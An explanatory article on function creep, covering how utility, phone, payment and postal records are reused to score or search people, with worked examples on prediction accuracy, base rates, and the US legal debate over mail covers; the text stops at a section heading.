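# Function creep: how infrastructure data collected for logistics comes to predict behavior

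## What function creep is

Function creep happens when people use a system, or the data in it, for purposes beyond those it was set up for. Alfonso Nguyen, a college counselor in Sacramento County, California, says that the local electricity utility, SMUD, gave his usage data to the police, and that officers have twice come to his home and demanded to search it. His account appears in *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD et al*, a page by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) about the lawsuit he joined.

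Electricity readings are one kind of operational data, the records an infrastructure service must create to deliver, connect, meter or bill. A utility that charges by use has to measure how much electricity each customer uses. A postal service has to read the address on a letter to deliver it. A mobile network has to identify which cell tower a phone is near before it can put a call through. The phone company then logs the numbers, the time, the duration and often the tower in a call detail record, so that it can bill the customer and settle accounts with other carriers.

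Customers can rarely refuse to have this data collected. Most homes have one set of power lines and one postal service that reaches every address, and changing phone company only changes which firm holds the records. A shopper can decline a loyalty card and still buy groceries, but few people can live without power or a phone. Consent therefore protects customers very little, and most of the protection has to come from limits on how the records may be used later.

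Once the records exist, using them for a second purpose takes little extra work. Carrigan (2015), in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, quotes a passage from Mark Andrejevic's book *Infoglut*, in which Andrejevic argues that analysts can use the tools that assess credit risk, or identify customers about to switch phone provider, on terrorism suspects with hardly any alteration. He concludes that function creep is "all but irresistible". His argument explains the temptation to reuse data but does not cover how often a law or an official's refusal prevents it.

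### Koops's definition

Authors used the term "function creep" for years without defining it. In *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) notes that hundreds of publications a year use it to criticize a technology or database, but that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. The term usually refers to a system's expansion beyond its original purpose. Koops defines it more narrowly, as a change in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data, meaning what the system is properly there to do. The change must be "imperceptibly transformative" and, for that reason, contestable.

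In this definition, a system's "proper activity" is what it is for, which is narrower than what it can do. An entry on *function creep* from a Utrecht digital-ethics site gives the example of a hammer, which someone could use to crush a skull but whose function is to hit nails. What counts as "proper" is therefore a judgment, and people can disagree about it.

A transformative change is a change in kind. A utility that switches from monthly to daily meter readings to bill more accurately collects more data, but its activity stays the same. If its staff start checking those readings for signs of crime, the activity changes, even though the meters are the same. The change is imperceptible when each step is small enough that people take it for more of the same. Koops draws on argumentation theory, the study of how people make and dispute arguments, and says that what looks like linear change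 is really non-linear. The change is contestable because people have not yet had the debate that a change of this size calls for.

Koops adds the absence of that argument to the idea of "use beyond the original purpose". Systems acquire new uses all the time, and people often call the result innovation. In the abstract of the working-paper version, Koops writes that function creep causes concern both because of the change itself and because the change is "insufficiently acknowledged as transformative". The second concern is about procedure, so a new use could be defensible on its merits and still be function creep if it was adopted without anyone defending it.

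This also explains why the term is a criticism. "Creep" suggests slowness, invisibility, stealth and uncanniness, but Koops complains in the article's introduction that the literature is incoherent about what exactly is wrong. The Collins English Dictionary defines *function creep* as a widening of use, especially when it may lead to an invasion of privacy. On Koops's account, the wrong need not involve privacy. Someone who calls a change function creep is alleging that the people in charge crossed a line without saying so, and is demanding that they give their reasons.

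In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Arif Kornweitz argues that this makes creep look too much like an exception, because developers build algorithmic systems to be flexible and repurposing is how those systems normally work. The essay's main example is the UN World Food Programme, which announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analytics company with ties to the intelligence sector, to streamline its logistics. The programme said Palantir had no access to its database of aid recipients. Red Crescent workers in Syria still feared retribution from the Assad government, which might suspect them of supplying data to American agencies. People were in danger even though no data-processing system had changed what it did.

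The example shows that holding data can be dangerous even without function creep, but this does not obviously count against the definition. Kornweitz has a stronger objection when he asks who gets to say what a system's purpose is. There may be no good answer for face recognition, which its makers sell for dozens of purposes. The question is easier to answer for utilities and postal services, because a statute, a tariff or a customer contract usually states what the service is for.

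### Adding a function and linking a system

An older, plainer Dutch definition comes from *Function creep en privacy* (Prins, de Vries and colleagues, 2011), a journal issue from the WODC, the Dutch justice ministry's research center. Under this definition, function creep occurs when people add new functions to a system that exists for other purposes, or when they link systems or data that served one function to systems or data that serve another.

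The two routes leave different evidence. When a utility's own analysts run a new kind of query, no data leave the company, and the evidence is in the work its staff do. When a phone company's logs flow into a police database, the phone company may operate exactly as before, and an auditor who checked only its billing system would find nothing new. Koops's wording refers to a single system and its activity, so it fits the first situation better. It fits the second only if the phone company's records and the police database are treated as one system.

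The Dutch definition doesn't require stealth either. Prins and colleagues say that the Dutch word *doelverschuiving*, a shift of goals, comes close to the English term but is not "creepy" enough. Yet they also say that the side effects need not be unforeseen. For example, governments that adopted security measures after September 11, 2001 reduced their citizens' privacy and accepted the loss for what they took to be a higher interest.

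*Function creep* (Prins, 2011), an article in the same issue, goes further and calls creep an inherent feature of innovation. It also raises a little-discussed risk, the loss of data quality. A letter carrier can deliver an envelope even if the person named on it moved out three years ago, but an investigator who uses that name to find out who lives there will get the wrong answer.

### Borderline cases

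A data breach is not function creep, and neither is a single lawful request in a criminal case. A thief who copies a phone company's logs may do more harm than any new use by the company would, but the company has not changed what the logs are for. When a detective obtains a court order for one burglary suspect's call records, the company looks them up once and continues to use its logs for billing. If such requests become so routine that the company builds a portal and assigns staff to handle them, answering the police has become one of its system's functions, and this may be function creep.

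It is harder to say whether a new use authorized by legislation counts as function creep. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) reads Koops as describing expansion beyond the original mandate "without an explicit decision". *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* (2026) similarly defines function creep as redeployment without clear legal authority or safeguards. Under either definition, a new use that a legislature debates and specifically votes for is not function creep, even if the law is bad.

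American prescription databases are a hard case for this position. They began as healthcare tools for prescribers. States then passed laws that explicitly opened them to law enforcement, and in many places they now serve criminal investigations. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, a paper on the design of medical records, still calls this function creep, and says the creep lies in the "incremental redefinition of permissible use". *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which concerns a Chinese identity scheme for AI agents, similarly warns that an authority allowed to trace people for serious crimes can come to trace them for administrative infractions and civil disputes, and that requiring legal process does not prevent this if the range of permitted legal instruments keeps growing.

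Koops's definition can accommodate both sides. A series of small laws can be function creep if sponsors present each as a minor extension of the last and no legislature votes on their combined effect, but a single law that openly names a new use is not.

When a system has two uses from the start, the public has to be told about both. Suppose a postal service installs cameras that photograph every envelope, and announces on the first day that the images will be used to sort the mail and to help investigators trace dangerous letters. Tracing a poisoned letter is then part of the system's proper activity. If that purpose appeared only in an internal plan, people could not contest it. *Purpose and Function Creep by Design* (Wisman, 2013) asks whether European Union policy on the Internet of Things (everyday objects with a network connection) amounts to function creep from the design stage, because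 the European Commission said comparatively little about the technology's potential for surveillance when promoting it.

The balance between two declared functions can also shift without anyone adding a new one. The postal service might use its images almost entirely for sorting in the first year, and by the tenth investigators might be searching them every hour. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* uses a separate term, convergence, for two functions that coexist while their relative weight changes. But if investigators go from tracing dangerous letters to tracing any letter that interests them, that is function creep in Koops's sense, because they have gone beyond the declared purpose.

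Another case is a utility that searches its own meter data for customers who bypass the meter. The utility already held these records, and meters exist so that it gets paid for electricity, so the change is barely transformative by Koops's standard. *Data Repurposing through Compatibility* (2023) sets a lower threshold for repurposing, which a system meets if it starts to predict a different target variable, the quantity a model estimates. Theft detection would probably qualify, because it makes a prediction where billing only calculates a sum. Under that approach, though, repurposing only triggers an assessment of whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one, which theft detection should pass easily.

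The answer changes once the utility looks for something other than its own losses. A household that uses a lot of power and pays for all of it causes the utility no loss. Searching for such households because some of them may be growing cannabis is police work, even if the analyst runs almost the same query on the same readings.

Some writers also apply the term to benign reuse. *Public health research using cell phone derived mobility data in sub-Saharan Africa* counts the use of call detail records in public health as function creep, alongside the driver's license, which began as a traffic-safety measure and gradually became a general form of identification. The article adds that ethical concern usually arises when the new function is less benign than the old. It reports that some experts predict methods for following epidemics and humanitarian crises through phone data will end up being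 used to track and prevent unwanted migration. This usage is looser than Koops's, which would exclude a health project that everyone had openly debated.

### When an agency's activities creep

*Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance*, a 2024 review of research on surveillance during the COVID-19 pandemic, distinguishes function creep from mission creep. Function creep is a slow, nearly imperceptible change in what a data-processing system does. Mission creep is the expansion of a project beyond its original aim, especially when it outlasts the crisis that prompted it.

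The difference matters for infrastructure because some of the organizations that run it employ their own investigators. Postal investigators who start to monitor public social media posts take nothing from the mail, so a rule about envelopes would not stop them, and only a limit on the agency's mission could.

The review also gives a reason for caution about the literature, since most of the thirty works that warned of either kind of creep were speculating. They pointed to responses to earlier emergencies, such as the surveillance that followed September 11, and reasoned that the pandemic might go the same way. To document a case, a researcher has to show what the system was for and that someone used it for something else.

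### Three forms of reuse

New uses of operational data mostly take one of three forms. An individual request is a demand for the records of a named person or address already under suspicion. A bulk search goes through everyone's records to find people who fit a pattern. In scoring, a company or agency uses a statistical model to give every person a numerical score that predicts behavior, such as repaying a loan.

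An individual request for phone records might cover one robbery suspect's calls in March. A bulk search might identify every phone that was near each of two robbed banks. A lender might score all of a phone company's subscribers by their calling habits.

These practices differ in where suspicion comes from. A detective who makes an individual request already has a suspect and wants evidence. In a bulk search, police use the records to find suspects. EFF's *First Amended Petition for Writ of Mandate and Complaint* (2022) alleges that Sacramento police received details of every home in a zip code that used more than a set amount of electricity, with no sign that they suspected any particular home. Scoring requires no suspicion. Everyone gets a score, and someone then decides which scores have consequences.

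Koops's point about change that only looks linear applies to the step from individual requests to bulk searches. Suppose an officer asks a utility about one address, then about ten, then about a whole zip code. At some point the officer is using the utility's records to find suspects rather than to investigate people already under suspicion, though the officer may feel that only the number of addresses has grown.

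### The basic legal terms

A warrant is a court order that allows investigators to search a place or seize things, including records. In the United States, a judge may issue one only if the investigators show probable cause, meaning sworn and reasonable grounds to expect evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe what they will search and seize. A subpoena is a written demand for documents or testimony. Prosecutors, grand juries and many government agencies can issue one without a judge's prior approval, and the records generally need only be relevant to the inquiry. The recipient can challenge a subpoena in court, but for operational data the recipient is usually the company, and the customer may never hear of it.

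The third-party doctrine is the US rule that people generally lose constitutional privacy protection for information they knowingly give to a company. The Supreme Court developed it in the 1970s, in cases about bank records and dialed telephone numbers. Nearly all privately held operational data came from customers. Where the doctrine applies, the Constitution does not require the government to get a warrant for that data, though a statute may. Judges and scholars disagree about how far the doctrine extends to services that people cannot realistically do without.

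Purpose limitation is the rule that data collected for one stated purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. The best-known version is Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which lets organizations collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) explains that an organization must set the purpose before it begins any processing, and that every later use is judged against that purpose. Customers therefore remain protected after they hand over their data, whereas under the third-party doctrine they largely lose protection.

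Purpose limitation has exceptions. The GDPR makes allowances for scientific research, treats further processing for statistical purposes as compatible, and lets the data holder go beyond the original purpose with the person's consent. Kornweitz adds that police and intelligence agencies with broad mandates can override the rule in the name of national security. Otherwise, whether a new use is allowed depends mostly on whether it is "incompatible" with the original purpose, and European law has a specific test for that.

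## How operational records predict behavior

An analyst can use a phone company's logs to predict whether a customer is poor or will repay a loan, even though the logs record neither. The analyst first gets the answer for a small group of customers from another source, then looks for differences in phone use between, for example, those who repaid and those who didn't. Applying those differences to everyone else gives the company estimates of things that most of its customers never told it.

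### From a log to a score

The starting point is a list of events. These four invented call records belong to one subscriber:

| Day and time | Direction | Other number | Length | Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 8:10 a.m. | Outgoing | A | 2 min | 14 |
| Monday 9:40 p.m. | Incoming | B | 11 min | 3 |
| Tuesday 8:05 a.m. | Outgoing | A | 1 min | 14 |
| Wednesday 11:30 p.m. | Outgoing | C | 6 min | 3 |

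The analyst turns the events into features, numbers that describe a person's habits. This subscriber made three of the four calls, was in touch with three people and used two towers. The calls lasted five minutes on average, and half were after 9 p.m. Two went to the same person at almost the same time in the morning, which suggests a routine. Both late calls went through tower 3, so the subscriber probably lives near it, and tower 14 may be close to work. All of this comes from metadata, not from the content of the calls.

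Real projects compute far more features. Björkegren and Grissen (2017), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, derived about 5,500 for each subscriber. They first counted events by type, such as calls at each hour or minutes spent with each contact. They then summarized each set of counts by its average, spread, trend and any repeating cycle. They picked features with a plausible link to repayment. For example, a monthly cycle in phone use may mean the person earns a salary.

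Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On (2015), in *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata*, took the opposite approach, using software that automatically generated several thousand features and dropped the ones that did not help with prediction. Some patterns found this way have a simple social explanation. The University of Washington's information school (UW iSchool, 2016) describes "flashing", in which a poorer person calls a wealthier friend and quickly hangs up so that the friend will call back.

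Next, the analyst needs a label, the outcome to predict, for at least some people. Labels might come from a billing department's list of who paid or from survey answers. A computer then searches for the combination of features that best reproduces the labels. A very simple fitted model, with invented numbers, might start everyone at 20 points, add 4 for each contact, and subtract 10 times the share of calls after 9 p.m. The subscriber above would score 20 + 12 − 5 = 27. Many real models combine dozens or hundreds of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. Because a model can fit the quirks of the people it was trained on, analysts leave some labeled people out of training and test the model on them.

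Finally, the analyst applies the model to people who never supplied a label. Blumenstock and colleagues surveyed 856 subscribers of Rwanda's largest phone network and, with their consent, matched the answers to their call records. They then predicted the wealth of the network's other 1.5 million users.

An analyst can predict something new from the same logs and features by changing only the label. Blumenstock and colleagues took different labels from their own survey and used the same call records to predict who owned a motorcycle and whose home had electricity. *Data Repurposing through Compatibility* counts a new target variable as repurposing, so by its standard each of these predictions was a new use of the data, even though it would look to a phone company's engineers like running the same program again.

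### How to read the accuracy figures

Most of these studies report the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who has the trait above a randomly chosen person who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect model would score 1. Suppose two borrowers default and three repay, giving six pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. If the model gives the defaulter the higher risk score in five of the six pairs, its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

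AUC is the area under a curve that plots the share of true cases a model catches against the share of other people it wrongly flags, as the cutoff for flagging someone changes. It sums up performance at every cutoff, so it is convenient for comparing models. It does not measure how many of the flagged people have the trait, because that also depends on how common the trait is.

### Wealth, loans and aid

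Researchers developed these methods on phone records mostly between 2010 and 2022, using models that are fairly simple by current standards. In Rwanda, the correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth was 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The AUC, a measure of accuracy where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.81 for identifying the poorest quarter of the sample and 0.72 for the poorest twentieth. For predicting whether a household owned a particular item, it ranged from 0.67 for a motorcycle to 0.88 for a refrigerator.

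The predictions were much better for places than for people. When Blumenstock and colleagues averaged them over each of Rwanda's 30 districts, the correlation with a government survey rose to about 0.92, because errors about individuals partly cancel out. A statistics office can therefore map poverty well with a model that is often wrong about individual subscribers, but a lender has to make decisions about those individuals.

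Björkegren and Grissen studied a phone company in a middle-income South American country that wanted to move prepaid customers to monthly bills, which meant giving them credit. The company chose customers permissively at first to learn who would pay, so the data include many people a cautious lender would have refused. Of the 7,068 customers who switched, 11% fell more than 15 days behind on their bills.

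Two standard models using call and text records from before the switch reached AUCs of 0.71 and 0.76, while models using credit-bureau files reached 0.52 and 0.57. No single phone feature correlated with repayment above about 0.16, so the predictive power came from combining many weak signals. The bureau files were a weak comparison, though, because many were nearly empty. During the data collection, Grissen also worked for the project's main partner, Entrepreneurial Finance Lab, which develops credit scores.

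The phone company later adopted a similar scoring system. This use is fairly close to the records' original purpose, since the company was deciding whom to trust with a phone bill. Björkegren and Grissen also suggest that phone companies could turn the data into a score for outside lenders. The calculation would hardly change, but call records would then help decide whether a bank lends someone money.

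Togo's government used phone records to choose who received aid. In April 2020 it launched a cash program called Novissi for people who had lost work in the COVID-19 lockdowns. It later wanted to extend the program to the poorest people in the country's 100 poorest cantons, which are small administrative areas, but it had no register of household incomes. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, surveyed 8,915 subscribers by phone. They trained a model on these subscribers' call, text, data and mobile-money records and used it to estimate the poverty of subscribers across the network.

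The program had enough money for 29% of the people who registered. The model used phone records to identify the poorest 29%, with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.59 to 0.64 for choosing whole areas. It missed 53% of the poorest subscribers, while the other methods available to the government would have missed between 59% and 78%.

Even that figure makes the model look slightly better than it is, because the phone survey was too short to measure consumption. Aiken and colleagues estimated it from household size, possessions and similar facts, a method that explained about 48% of the variation in consumption in an earlier survey. In their simulation of a nationwide program, the phone model missed 50% of the poorest, and a rule that simply paid agricultural workers missed 48%.

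### Whether scores last and transfer

A lender trains a model on past customers and uses it on future ones, so a test on people from the same period can be misleading. When Björkegren and Grissen trained their models on earlier customers and tested them on later ones, one AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.60 and the other from 0.71 to 0.63, partly because the models had picked up events that affected everyone in a given week. Versions that compared customers only with others from the same week started lower, at 0.62 and 0.63, but changed less, to 0.64 and 0.59. Björkegren and Grissen treat this as a rough check, since they had only one later period to test on.

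Togo's scores were also less reliable when the model and phone records were about 18 months out of date. Accuracy fell by 4–6%, and precision, the share of selected people who really were poor, fell by 10–14%. These losses were nearly as large as the model's advantage over choosing by area. The old scores partly reflected circumstances that had since changed. Phone numbers had changed too, and 21% of those in the 2020 survey had not been on the network in 2019.

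*Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) applied the same analysis in four countries. Phone logs reflect long-term wealth better than whether someone has enough to eat this month. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth, measured by possessions, was 0.59 in Togo, 0.44 in Côte d'Ivoire, 0.42 in Malawi and 0.20 in Afghanistan. Correlations for food security were only 0.04 to 0.17, and none for income exceeded 0.03.

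Much of the difference in accuracy between countries probably comes from who was sampled. The Togo and Côte d'Ivoire samples covered the whole country, while the Afghan sample covered rural households in a single province. Accuracy dropped when the two national samples were restricted to only urban or only rural people. Part of a national model's accuracy therefore comes from separating urban people from rural people, and its overall accuracy overstates how well it can distinguish people within either group.

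Accuracy depends on the trait being predicted as well as the place. *Poverty Mapping*, a 2026 review, describes another Afghan analysis in which phone records identified households that qualified as "ultra-poor" with an AUC of 0.68, close to the 0.73 from a list of possessions. The review also reports that adding survey data to the phone records raised the AUC to 0.78.

*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) tested phone scores on 5,006 households in one district of Bangladesh. The AUC was 0.61, barely above the 0.58 from asking community members to rank their neighbors and far below the 0.82 from a survey of household characteristics and possessions. Of the households selected using phone scores, 32% were among the poorest 21%, compared with the 21% expected from random selection.

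These studies trained a new model in each country, so they do not show whether a model fitted in Togo would work in Malawi. The four-country and Bangladesh studies also measured living standards only once, so they could not test whether scores stay accurate over time. The evidence favors retraining the model for each population and repeating the survey often, which makes a score more expensive than it first appears.

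### Models trained on payment records

Payment companies record every transaction because they have to move the money and settle accounts, so these records are operational data too. Several firms now train transformers, the kind of neural network behind large language models, directly on sequences of transactions. The network learns features from the data, so analysts no longer have to design them.

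*TREASURE* (2025) presents a Visa model that learns by predicting each cardholder's next transaction. Visa trained it on six billion card transactions, according to *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business transactions. *TREASURE* tests how well the model predicts the merchant, city and amount, and how well it detects abnormal behavior. Detecting stolen cards is closely related to running a payment network, but a forecast of where someone will shop next could be used for other purposes.

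*PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general model that Revolut, a British financial-technology company, trained to fill in hidden parts of customers' banking records. The model turns a customer's history into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes it. Analysts can feed these embeddings into a simple model to score credit, detect fraud or predict how much a customer will be worth to the company.

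Embeddings reduce the work needed to predict a new outcome. Björkegren and Grissen chose their phone features to predict repayment, and someone predicting another outcome would have had reason to choose different ones. An embedding is made before anyone has chosen an outcome, so a bank with a set of labels and a simple model can start predicting something new about every customer without going back to the raw records.

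The gain in accuracy can be small. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025), from the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, reports that a transformer improved the AUC for predicting credit default by 1.25%, about three times the typical gain from a new model that makes a significant business difference. Nubank deployed such models to more than 100 million users, so a slight improvement changes many decisions. *CADENCE* notes that Revolut's model was only modestly better at predicting whether a subscription payment would recur, and that making it a hundred times larger hardly changed the result.

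### Why rare behavior is hard to find

Accuracy figures are of little use in judging a bulk search without the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait. In a hypothetical case, investigators search the records of 500,000 households for a behavior found in 1,000 of them (0.2%). Their test correctly flags 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

The test correctly flags 900 households. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 499,000, or 9,980. Only about 8% of the 10,880 flagged households are true cases, so an officer who visited them all would go to about eleven wrong homes for every right one.

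In general, the share of flagged households that are true cases is:

(base rate × catch rate) ÷ [(base rate × catch rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-flag rate]

The next table keeps the same invented test and population and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | True cases among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 90 | 9,998 | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 900 | 9,980 | 8% |
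| 2% | 9,000 | 9,800 | 48% |
| 11% | 49,500 | 8,900 | 85% |

The number of wrong flags changes little until the behavior becomes common. When a behavior is rare, almost everyone lacks it and could be wrongly flagged, so even a small error rate produces a long list. Catching more of the true cases helps little. At a base rate of 0.2% and a false-flag rate of 2%, only 9% of flags would be correct even if the test caught every case. To make half the flags correct, the investigators would have to cut the false-flag rate to about 0.18%.

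The last row uses the default rate among the customers Björkegren and Grissen studied. Missed payments and poverty are common enough for an imperfect score to be useful, but most serious crimes are much rarer. An official who saw a scoring system work well for loans could easily expect too much of it in a search for criminals. The invented test is also generous, since its AUC would be at least 0.94, higher than that of any phone-record model above.

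A second test can shorten the list. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, investigators could apply it to the 10,880 flagged households and keep about 810 true cases and 200 false ones, so about 80% of the remaining flags would be right. But two scores computed from the same log usually share many errors. Both would probably flag a household with an unusual but innocent routine, so the second test has to use other evidence.

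### The case for scoring people without paper records

The strongest argument for this kind of reuse is that many people have no other record to show a lender. In the South American country studied, only 34% of adults had a bank account, while 89% of households had a mobile phone. Models built on phone records worked about as well for customers with no credit file, whom a bureau could not score, as for customers with one. Among people without files whose predicted risk matched that of the safer half of customers with files, only 6.6% defaulted. Without the phone records, some of these people would have had trouble borrowing.

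M-Shwari, a Kenyan lending service that began in 2012, judged borrowers by a simple rule based on their use of mobile money, and dozens of similar products followed. Björkegren and Grissen cite a 2018 estimate that 27% of Kenya's population had taken out a digital loan. This shows that people want the loans, but not whether borrowers end up better off.

The case for using phone records to target aid rests mostly on cost and speed. The Rwandan phone survey cost $12,000 and took four weeks, while a typical national household survey costs more than $1 million and takes 12 to 18 months. Programs can give the money they save on finding the poor to the poor. In Bangladesh, Aiken and colleagues estimated that a household survey was worth its extra cost, since it delivered 58.5% of the benefit of perfect targeting, compared with 45.1% for phone scores. In Togo, where surveys cost more and phone scores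 were more accurate, phone scores delivered slightly more than surveys, 68.1% compared with 65.7%. The researchers estimated that phone-based selection would be the better choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programs, mainly those with small budgets per household screened.

Scoring also doesn't have to expose people's raw records. In Bangladesh, the researchers included only households that had consented, and gave the phone companies' staff the code to compute the features so that they never saw the call logs. This protects the details of people's calls, but their scores can still affect them.

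### Proxies, appeals and gaming

One objection is that a score may stand in for ethnicity or poverty. In Togo, a model that used only where people made calls had a correlation of 0.35 with estimated consumption, compared with 0.41 for the full model. If ethnic groups live in different regions, a model that uses location can treat them differently without any data on ethnicity.

Aiken and colleagues checked for this and found that the phone model did not create significant exclusion errors for any ethnic group. Accuracy differed slightly between groups, and choosing by area produced larger disparities. The result is reassuring about this program, but the check relied on a household survey that had recorded ethnicity, so a company that has only call records cannot run it.

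The audit also covered only households with phone records. In rural Togo, 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men, and anyone without access to a phone could not receive the money. That gap does not appear in a comparison of errors among phone users.

A credit score that acts as a proxy for poverty can make loans harder to get for the people who most need them. Call records do carry information about wealth, as the Rwandan results show. But Björkegren and Grissen's evidence suggests that their score did more than separate heavy phone users from light ones: the amount of phone use had a correlation of only −0.03 with repayment, and the model worked about equally well at each level of use. They also left out the identity of people's contacts, because they were "hesitant to suggest" that someone's friends should affect their chance of a loan. Another lender with the same records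 could include those contacts.

Scores are also hard to contest. A borrower can tell a credit bureau that a debt on file was paid. But in the South American data, the phone feature with the strongest link to repayment measured how closely a person's daily texting followed one repeating cycle. Few customers could say whether their figure was correct, and a correct figure might still lead to the wrong conclusion about them. Mistakes can also arise when a family shares a phone, because the method gives everyone on the account a single score, so one person's habits can lead a lender to deny another a loan.

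Explaining the score would help, but it also shows people how to change it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, note that European law requires "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems, while companies often keep their rules secret to prevent gaming. In their experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, an app recorded how participants used their phones and paid them if, for example, it classified them as high earners. When the researchers disclosed the rule, the predictive performance of standard models fell by 23% on average.

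Some habits were much easier to fake than others. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) gives an example of a disclosed rule that started at 200 Kenyan shillings, subtracted money for texts and added 5 shillings for every ten calls made. Changing the number of calls they made was an estimated fourteen or so times as costly for participants as changing the number of texts they sent. With a model that accounted for these costs, disclosure reduced performance by only about 8%. A lender therefore cannot justify refusing to explain its scores simply by saying that disclosure would make them useless.

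People already change their behavior to qualify for loans outside experiments. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which one of the five most common reasons for saving money in a digital account was to qualify for a larger loan. Extra savings may benefit a customer, but calls made only to raise a score cost money and make the record of how that person lives less accurate.

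## Address versus contents: mail covers and mail imaging

The outside of an envelope holds metadata, much as a call record does. It gives the recipient's name and address, usually the sender's too, and often a postmark, but not the message. US law has treated the outside and inside of a letter differently since the nineteenth century. Investigators need a warrant to open sealed mail, but they need only the Postal Service's approval for a mail cover, a record that postal staff make of what is on the outside.

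In May 2023, eight senators from both parties, including Ron Wyden and Rand Paul, objected to this arrangement. They asked the Postal Inspection Service, the Postal Service's law enforcement arm, to get a federal judge's approval before recording anyone's mail (U.S. Senate letter, 2023). The chief postal inspector, Gary Barksdale (2023), replied a month later that the existing rules already protected privacy well enough.

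### The argument that permits mail covers

Barksdale's legal case comes down to four steps:

1. A carrier has to read the address to deliver a letter.
2. People cannot reasonably expect privacy in what the carrier may read.
3. Writing it down reveals nothing that the carrier could not already see.
4. Investigators therefore need no warrant to have it written down.

The oldest authority for this is *Ex parte Jackson* (1878), a Supreme Court case about a man convicted of mailing a lottery circular. The Court held that sealed letters in the mail have the same protection as papers in the sender's home, "except as to their outward form and weight". The Court did not mention a running list of someone's correspondents. Barksdale writes that the Post Office Department interpreted *Jackson* to allow mail covers and issued regulations for them the following year.

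A century later, in *United States v. Choate* (1978), the federal appeals court for the western states reversed a trial judge who had ruled that a mail cover needed a warrant. By then the constitutional test was whether a person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. The court found that people have no such expectation for the outside of an envelope, because they know postal workers read it. Barksdale says that courts have ruled consistently on this point, and the senators cite no contrary decision.

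The legal position is therefore fairly settled, but each step in the argument is weaker than it looks.

Carriers must read the delivery address, but the Postal Service uses the return address mainly when delivery fails. For an investigator watching a suspect's incoming mail, the return address is the valuable part because it identifies the sender. The suspect does not control it, since senders such as clinics and banks decide what to print on their envelopes.

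The claim that nothing a carrier may read is private depends on treating the carrier and the police as the same audience. Someone may not mind a letter carrier noticing an envelope from a political group, but may mind a great deal if the FBI records it. The senators argue that mail covers can reveal people's political leanings, religious beliefs and the causes they support, and so threaten freedom of association as well as privacy. They also point out that agencies need a court order to monitor email metadata. Congress created that protection by statute and could do the same for paper mail, whatever the Constitution requires.

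Recording the address on one envelope adds little, but a mail cover usually lasts for weeks. In an invented example, a month of one person's mail might include letters from a union, a mosque, a cancer clinic, a debt collector and a sister in El Paso. Different carriers may have delivered them, and none would be likely to remember them all. Investigators can keep the list, copy it and compare it with other lists. As with call records, a person's habits become visible only when someone puts the events together.

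Barksdale addresses a version of this objection. The senators had asked whether the Inspection Service reviewed its rules after *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which required a warrant for a suspect's phone location history. He answers that the ruling was narrow and left "conventional surveillance techniques" alone, and that knowing where a mail piece came from and went is very different from knowing where a person was at every minute for several years. Envelopes do reveal much less than location data, but he compares years of tracking with a single mail piece. A fair comparison would be between years of tracking and everything a person received during the mail cover.

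Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that the Constitution does not require a warrant. The senators note that no law obliges the Inspection Service to run mail covers for other agencies or to keep them secret from the people it monitors. The Service could already ask for a judge's approval. The senators also want it to notify people afterward, unless a judge allows a delay, and to publish yearly statistics.

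### When agencies opened the letters

The distinction between address and contents only works if the people handling the mail respect it. During the Cold War, the CIA first asked to copy the outsides of letters traveling between the United States and the Soviet Union through New York, but its officers were soon opening the letters.

A Senate committee chaired by Frank Church exposed the program in the mid-1970s. According to the 2023 U.S. Senate letter, the committee found that the CIA had photographed the outsides of more than two million pieces of mail and opened hundreds of thousands of letters. The correspondents included prominent activists and authors.

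Barksdale argues that this history does not count against mail covers, because opening a letter is not a mail cover, whatever the agencies called it. He says the agencies opened letters from 1953 on against express instructions and hid this from the Post Office Department and the postal inspectors.

That account is too favorable to his own agency. The Church Committee also reported that William Cotter, who became chief postal inspector in 1969, already knew about the openings from his earlier career at the CIA. Cotter was the official best placed to enforce the limit the CIA was breaking, but the openings continued until 1973, when he pressed the CIA either to get high-level approval or to stop.

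Barksdale is correct that the law forbade what the CIA did. But in practice, an officer allowed to photograph an envelope also has the letter in his hands and could open it. Machines that photograph mail reduce this risk, since an investigator can now get the image without touching the letter.

The committee recommended that only the attorney general authorize requests for mail covers. Barksdale calls the idea problematic because it would concentrate authority and conflict with the Postal Service's statutory powers, and it was never adopted. Instead, the postmaster general issued stricter regulations, which the Postal Service republished in the Federal Register in 1975 so that the public could find them. The Postal Service kept the power to approve requests, under rules that it wrote and could amend.

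### How an investigator gets a mail cover

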